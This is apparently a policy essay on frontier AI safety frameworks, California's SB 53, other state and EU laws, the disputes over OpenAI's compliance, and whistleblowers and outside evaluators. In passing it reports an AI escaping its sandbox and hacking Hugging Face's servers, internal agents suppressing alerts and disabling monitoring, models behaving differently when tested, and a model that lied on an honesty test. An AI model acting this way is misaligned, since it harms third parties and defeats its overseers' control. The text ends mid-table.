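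There are reasons to doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. That may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. A company can also gain from a well-publicised pause when safety campaigners are criticising it. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut earlier that month, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Still, whatever the motive, putting plans on hold for six weeks and reassigning more than 100 engineers was expensive, and Google's ethics principles led to few sacrifices of that size.

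Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is still a sort of if-then commitment, but the condition is now what Anthropic's leaders believe. In 2023 it was a score on a list of tasks, and the board had to approve any change to it.

### Promises and restraint

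The second prediction was that companies would reinterpret or withdraw promises that became burdensome. It has been largely accurate about the promises themselves. Anthropic withdrew its pause rule before the rule could require a long pause. OpenAI reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if a rival did, and later interpreted an instruction to halt in a way that let much of its work continue. Google and OpenAI interpreted "release" and "frontier" narrowly when a system card was late or missing. Google's exclusion of weapons, which dated from the 2018–2019 principles, lasted more than twice as long as Anthropic's pause rule.

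Companies do sometimes make sacrifices for safety, and reading the prediction to mean that they never do would be misleading. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training and releases, and OpenAI shelved a model. The only close parallel from the period of the ethics principles is Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's cloud competition in 2018, for which Google also gave a second reason. One thing that changed in 2026 was the danger. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and managers can respond more quickly to an accident at their own company than to a policy written three years earlier.

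Only Astra's slowdown clearly followed from a published threshold. The other delays depended on leaders' judgement and can be reversed without breaking a promise, so they are less reliable protection, especially if a competitor gets ahead or new leaders take over. Like Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) now has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. A company may not need anyone's permission to relax those extra practices.

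The evidence also comes almost entirely from two companies that publish more than most of their rivals, and most of it is self-reported. If OpenAI's revision removes the instruction to halt, the company will have followed Anthropic's example. If the revision keeps the instruction and defines adequate safeguards precisely enough for an outsider to check, and OpenAI then accepts a long delay to comply, the prediction will have failed in the case that matters most.

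## Laws that require developers to follow their own safety policies

In January 2026 California became the first American state to make large developers follow their own safety frameworks, under a law known as SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it after the failure of SB 1047, a much stricter bill he had proposed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely, and would also have placed duties on computing providers and auditors. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law.

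Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to this modest bill in July 2025, then removed it before the final version. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The industry was divided, however. An analysis for the California Assembly lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, two trade groups among its opponents, and three more that would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

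### What SB 53 requires

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A developer of this size has to do the following:

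- It must publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally.
- It must follow that framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
- When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card is enough.
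- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.
- It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

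A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident of a kind described earlier, such as help with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million.

The law sets few standards for how good a framework has to be. A developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects. One of these is the use of third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't require developers to use them.

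The duties to publish are firmer. Under SB 53, a developer could be penalised for a delay like Google's in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It might still avoid a penalty by arguing that the first release was experimental, because the law does not count giving outsiders a model as deployment if the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may become a bigger problem as training becomes more efficient. Critics of SB 1047 had already argued that such a threshold could miss smaller models with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

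### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. Like California, New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, enacted in 2026, which makes developers submit to independent audits.

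| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose how much it used | The same | Expected under the Code, with exceptions |
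| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three states have also prepared for a national law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each state lets developers meet some of their state duties by complying with a federal standard, if state officials decide that the standard is at least substantially equivalent. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports, while Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits. The law firm suggests that these clauses may also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law overrides the state laws.

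European law depends less on what a company has promised. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model and report serious incidents, regardless of its own policy. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Commission that it complies with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, much as developers do in California.

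The European rules also cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, fine a provider and, in serious cases, order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are four months old, so the Commission's use of them provides little evidence yet.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three American laws and finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Bailey considers mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

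### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

The first dispute was the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. The model was the first that OpenAI rated high-risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special measures to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the system card published with the model, where it called the framework's wording ambiguous. It also said that the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its experts' opinion, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that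 an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", Nolan reported.

The complaint looks fairly strong. OpenAI's reading depends on a condition that it spelled out only when it released the model, and it could not directly measure the ability in question. An honest misreading might reduce the penalty, but it would not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework.

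However, OpenAI could have avoided the whole dispute by adding the condition to its framework before the release and publishing a justification. This would not have changed how dangerous the model was. On these facts, SB 53 penalises careless drafting at least as much as risk.

Google had a similar argument with the Midas Project that month. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing ones applied, and later that it had done additional tests. A week after the release, it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. In *AI companies are testing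 the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay drawing on the Midas Project's research, Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The inference is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it.

### Missing risk tiers, September 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and identified it as the framework that California's law requires. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had already broken it by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

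OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of rising danger for every category except manipulation. For example, a model is in the second tier for loss of control if it does sustained, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection. But Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the three models mentioned neither the tiers nor the categories. The cards instead used OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It also said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach and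 that the newer one explained how its practices fitted the legal requirements.

In its policy, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It does not plainly promise there to publish a tier for every model. A complaint based only on the missing labels might therefore fail.

OpenAI has more difficulty with the statute. Its framework says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it did this for GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results when it released the model. If it did not, it may have departed from the framework. OpenAI could answer that the tests in its system cards amounted to such an assessment under another name, and an investigator would have to compare the two. This answer is quite convincing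 for cyber offence, because the description of the third tier almost matches that of the "Critical" level, which OpenAI had publicly assigned to Astra. It is less convincing for loss of control, which had no older category to rely on.

### Why OpenAI keeps two documents

OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond its legal duties, and there is a good case for this. A safety team is more likely to try a strict, untested rule if a failed experiment does not break the law. The definitions also differ, because a legal document has to follow each statute's thresholds for computing power, which may have little to do with danger.

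The legal document is also broader than the voluntary one in some respects. It counts an incident with more than 50 deaths as severe, whereas the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It also covers manipulation, which European rules require companies to consider. The law has therefore brought back a subject close to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and it has not written any tiers for it.

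It is weaker on what happens next. Even at the highest tier, it has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but OpenAI decides what is acceptable and says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

The division could matter a lot in a future dispute. In February, the Midas Project could argue that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has had a stronger reply, that the Preparedness Framework is no longer the document the law refers to. A court might not treat the two documents as fully separate, because OpenAI also says that together they describe its practices. Still, the company's most demanding promise is now mainly in the document with less legal force.

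Anthropic had made the same move in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls its Frontier Compliance Framework "significantly thinner" than its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. When Anthropic dropped its pause rule two months later, it was therefore changing a voluntary policy, although it had supported the law that requires developers to follow their own safety policies.

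### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to hack into Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. This was close to what legislators had feared, since SB 53 mentions both autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Yet the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

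The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations. Three of them require harm: a death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A break-in at one company with no reported deaths or injuries does not meet the definition.

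The fourth clause applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results. Escaping from a sandbox may not count, because a model can break through a barrier without deceiving its developer. The clause also excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI had been testing the model's hacking skills, so a lawyer could also dispute whether that exclusion applied.

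SB 53 covers models before their release by requiring developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to report on those risks every three months. But a quarterly summary is slow, and the public cannot see it. If OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, the state might have learned of it only from Hugging Face.

A month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

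OpenAI's proposed definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and because it uses the word "could", it would also cover some near misses. But it looks too closely modelled on one event. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is an obvious warning sign, but the proposed definition would not have covered it because no third party was involved. The fourth part of the existing definition comes closer to covering it, if the agents used deception and the risk was great enough.

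### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. His two main claims do not rest on SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct, by deceiving the public about its safety and security. He also alleges that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with a right shared by everyone, in this case the right to a safe internet.

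*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The company said it had since published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

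The outcome is hard to predict. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying that the public nuisance and unfair competition claims rest on "novel, untested legal arguments". In American courts, public nuisance cases have mainly concerned products such as firearms and opioids, and unfair competition cases usually concern false advertising or price-fixing. Vartanian added that suing after the damage is done is "a losing strategy" when AI agents can escape and attack on their own.

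So a public authority has acted against a frontier developer, but over an incident that SB 53 did not cover and mostly under laws that do not mention AI. By early December the state had announced no penalty under SB 53, and neither of the Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI had led to a public case. Bonta may still be investigating them. A prosecutor would also find a case about one company's disputed wording less attractive than one about a hack that made headlines around the world, especially with the penalty capped at $1 million per violation.

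### Does the law reward smaller promises?

SB 53 makes a company's safety promises binding but does not require the company to make them, so a cautious lawyer will advise promising less. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI published a framework saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and explained that the rule did not apply to models of that kind. If a company did this today, the Attorney General could compare the model's score with the published limit. A company that foresees this may replace the number in its framework with a vaguer phrase such as "acceptable levels".

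Gallagher argues that SB 53's penalty is trivial and that companies are moving their serious promises out of the law's reach. At a valuation of $730 billion, a $1 million fine is to OpenAI what 14 cents would be to a household worth $100,000. These criticisms are in some tension, because companies would have had little reason to move their promises if they feared only the fine. They probably worry more about a public finding that they broke a safety law, a court case in which they must hand over internal documents, and further lawsuits that build on the result. This suggests that the law has more influence than the size of the fine implies, but that some of this influence leads companies to write more cautiously rather than act more cautiously.

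Higher fines alone would make that worse, because they raise the cost of breaking a promise but leave a company free not to make one. Audits alone wouldn't solve the problem either. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. The Illinois law may have this weakness. Its auditors can expose a company that ignores its framework, but a company can pass the audit by following a framework that requires little of it.

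Gallagher's preferred model is financial accounting, where an expert non-profit body supervised by a federal regulator, rather than the companies themselves, writes the rules that auditors apply to American companies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has defended the looser approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. The EU's late standards for high-risk systems illustrate this difficulty. But it is an argument against legislators writing the tests, and it does not explain why each company should write its own.

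Another way to judge SB 53 is by what it reveals. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, makes them disclose what they do, and checks their claims. On this view, a modest framework does less harm because the public can see its limits and demand more. The two OpenAI documents partly support this, since anyone can compare them and see that only one contains the instruction to halt.

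California's ability to check developers' claims is much less developed than its trust in them. The state has to rely on the companies' own accounts of their tests, and in July it learned of the year's most important incident because OpenAI chose to announce it. The Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

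### Misled consumers and investors

A company's public promise may have consequences even if the company leaves it out of its legal framework. The table compares the three main ways this can happen.

| | SB 53 | California's Unfair Competition Law | US securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The Attorney General | Public prosecutors, and consumers who lost money | Investors and the federal regulator |
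| What they must show | The company departed from its framework or misled people about it | The company's conduct was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | The company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors |
| Effect of openly weakening a promise | Lawful, if the company publishes a justification | A good defence for later conduct, unless it is unfair or unlawful in itself | A good defence, if the company tells investors |

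Consumer law has a clear advantage over SB 53 because it applies no matter which document contains the promise. Bonta's claim concerns what OpenAI told the public about safety and security in general. A company that puts its strongest promises in a voluntary policy and then ignores them would give a prosecutor good evidence. The possible remedies are also stronger, since a court can order the company to change how it works.

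Now that Anthropic has offered shares to the public, its statements can also mislead investors. Under US law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material falsehood in the offering documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. Congress protects many honest forecasts by listed companies from such suits, but not those made in initial public offerings. A company therefore takes a larger legal risk by falsely telling investors that it follows its safety policy than by making the same claim on a blog. As a listed company, Anthropic must also keep its later statements to investors accurate.

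This may improve disclosure more than safety, because a company can protect itself by adding warnings, as Anthropic did. Courts are also reluctant to treat statements of values as facts. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's ethics code. The judges considered such a code inherently aspirational. Courts would have treated most of the ethics principles of 2018 and 2019 the same way. A frontier commitment with a number in it, such as xAI's, would be harder to dismiss, which gives companies another reason to avoid numbers.

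Investors' interests also differ from the public's. Investors lose money when a scandal lowers the share price, but they can also lose money when a company keeps a promise to pause. Many would therefore not want to make a company be careful, and securities law does not let them do so. It lets them sue when a company has hidden the truth.

### How the fifth prediction fared

The fifth prediction was that law would follow public incidents, borrow the wording of the pledges, and arrive late or in a weaker form. It was right about the wording. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", and that the state needed to standardise them. They borrowed capability thresholds, safeguards, system cards and model-weight security. New York and Illinois followed the same pattern.

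The ethics principles forecast a longer delay between voluntary commitments and binding law than occurred. SB 53 came into force two years and five months after the first White House commitments and about 19 months after Seoul, while the rules that grew out of the EU's 2019 guidelines took far longer. One reason is that the EU had to wait for standards bodies to define human oversight, whereas California required each developer to follow the safety policy it had already written. Relying on those policies made the law quicker to bring into force, but also weaker.

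The prediction that laws would be weak has held so far in the United States. Later state laws dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and only Illinois kept compulsory audits. It is too early to judge the prediction in Europe, where the AI Act sets duties that companies cannot change, but the Commission has only just gained the power to impose fines.

The first laws came before any serious incident, which counts against the prediction, but the attempt to strengthen them came after one. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. On 18 November he released their recommendations for compulsory independent oversight, enforceable safety standards, limits on AI that improves itself, and a state power to shut down a dangerous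 model in an emergency. As recently as June, CSIS had found that compulsory shutdown had lost support and that none of the newer state bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it.

These are still proposals. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). California enacted a weak law without an incident, but if the legislature agrees to these proposals, it will have enacted a strong one only after an AI broke into another company.

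## Staff, auditors and whistleblowers as a check on safety promises

California learned of the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI, but months before it happened, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this account, and twenty House Democrats repeated it in a letter of 29 October 2026, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors knowing what had happened, but the result suggests that the two employees were right about the monitoring.

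Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that AI developers lacked the professional and legal accountability that makes medicine's principles effective. Frontier developers now have safety staff and outside evaluators working in their offices, and whistleblowers have some legal protection.

### What a safety researcher can refuse to do

Engineers who design bridges and large buildings in the United States need a state licence. They must put public safety ahead of their client's wishes, and a builder usually cannot get a permit without an engineer's seal on the plans. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design.

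Nobody needs a licence to train or test an AI model. The council that writes the American engineering exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most states also let manufacturers employ unlicensed engineers, and many people who design cars or aircraft have no licence, but government agencies set binding safety standards for those products.

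Under the ACM's code of ethics, computing professionals, including AI researchers, must report signs of risk and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The code does not protect them if they are fired for doing so.

The nearest equivalent to an engineer's seal is the approval of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models and, with the chief executive, makes the final judgement on each Risk Report. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan has more authority than any of the ethics staff in the interview studies had, but he is hardly independent of the people who build the models. If other employees complain about the officer through Anthropic's reporting channel, at least one board member must receive the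 complaint. The policy does not give other employees a right to refuse work or block a release.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to study how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

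Vox then reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Under these terms, a researcher could have lost far more than a job, whereas an engineer who refuses to approve a design may lose a client.

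In June, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," they wrote, as quoted by The Verge. In July, according to Whistleblower Network News, five senators questioned OpenAI about its staff agreements. Their questions followed reports that employees had accused the company of rushing safety tests and that whistleblowers had complained to the federal securities regulator.

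Altman said that summer that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested shares from the agreements, CapEdge reported. He also repeated the promise of 20 per cent of computing power for safety, although the team meant to receive it no longer existed. Anthropic's policy now rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that such terms exist.

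Employees thus gained the right to criticize OpenAI after leaving, which was a small concession for the company, but OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. The campaign also influenced legislation. Booth (2025) describes the whistleblower protections in SB 53 as a response to employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies whose agreements had restricted what they could say.

### The dismissals of October 2026

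On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety. A week later they published a letter disputing the company's account.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave few details in public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. The House Democrats' letter says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt,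 then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had reason to worry about security at the time, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the testing organisation METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

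The two sides may disagree more about what was sensitive and who could approve sharing it than about what happened. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and disappearing messages leave little that could prove either side right. A company that promises to protect its secrets from theft can reasonably restrict such chats. Google also cited the handling of confidential files when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell in 2021.

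The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety committees, whereas a doctor or engineer accused of misconduct can usually put a case to a licensing board independent of the employer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, but they could not compel a reply. By August, The Next Web had counted five letters from members of Congress to AI companies, but no hearings or subpoenas.

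### Whom SB 53 protects

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects two kinds of report. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, including a company's failure to follow its own safety framework. "Covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. In both cases the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

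A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made a report every month on its response, and tell its board about the reports every quarter. An employee who is punished for a protected report can sue, and once there is evidence of retaliation, the company has to prove that it acted for another reason. These protections are stronger than those Google's researchers had in 2020.

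Late amendments narrowed the protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The final version covers only employees, which leaves out contractors and the staff of outside evaluators. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry and do much of the work of attacking models to find weaknesses.

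It is also uncertain who counts as "covered". LawAI thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Tech Policy Press calls the definition "quite narrow" and expects long and expensive litigation. The reported danger must also meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to one person. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53, so a lawsuit by the employee is the greater threat.

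The two employees who warned OpenAI about its monitoring show how this could matter. SB 53 protects reports to a manager, but not every warning that a critical safety incident may happen. To be protected, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that OpenAI was breaking the law or that the danger was catastrophic. The break-in that followed did not even meet the state's threshold for an incident report. Nobody is known to have punished the two employees, but their managers overruled them, which SB 53 does not forbid.

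The law might not help the three dismissed researchers much more. A protected report has to go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over the employee or the problem, and METR and Redwood Research are none of these. Unless the three had also made a protected report, OpenAI could probably dismiss them for their contacts with outsiders without breaking this part of the law.

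### How much outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, for several reasons. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone cannot show. And a model may recognise the test and behave differently. The Hugging Face incident, which began during development, supports the first point. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator.

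When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release, and talk directly to staff. They can therefore check whether the company keeps promises that outsiders cannot verify.

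METR will publish its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings. But Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report on METR's access (Akinai, 2026). This arrangement improves on the council that Google appointed in 2019, whose discussions Google itself was going to summarise.

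OpenAI has been more cautious. Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026, which sets a deadline for bringing in outside auditors, and did not mention Altman's promise. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI reinterpreted that promise within about two months.

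Government institutes are in a different position because taxpayers fund them. In August 2024 the American AI Safety Institute, since renamed, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. That November it and its British counterpart published the results of their joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes could advise a company to delay a release, but those agreements did not give them the European Commission's new power to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

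### Who pays, and what a bad finding does

Anthropic has fairly strict rules on the independence of external reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewers, the individuals involved and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in the company. The individuals and their superiors also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic also says that a reviewer's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

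METR comes close to this ideal. It has relied on donations and, at least until 2025, took no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they gave it free access to their models. Accenture fits the ideal less clearly. It earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up independent evaluation. Accenture has a large business outside AI, so it could survive losing Anthropic's favour, but it would still have reason to avoid a finding that frightened its clients.

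Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, since the companies they check also pay them. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the non-audit work that auditors could do for such clients and created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI evaluators have no similar supervisor, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

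| | Financial auditor | Licensed engineer | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
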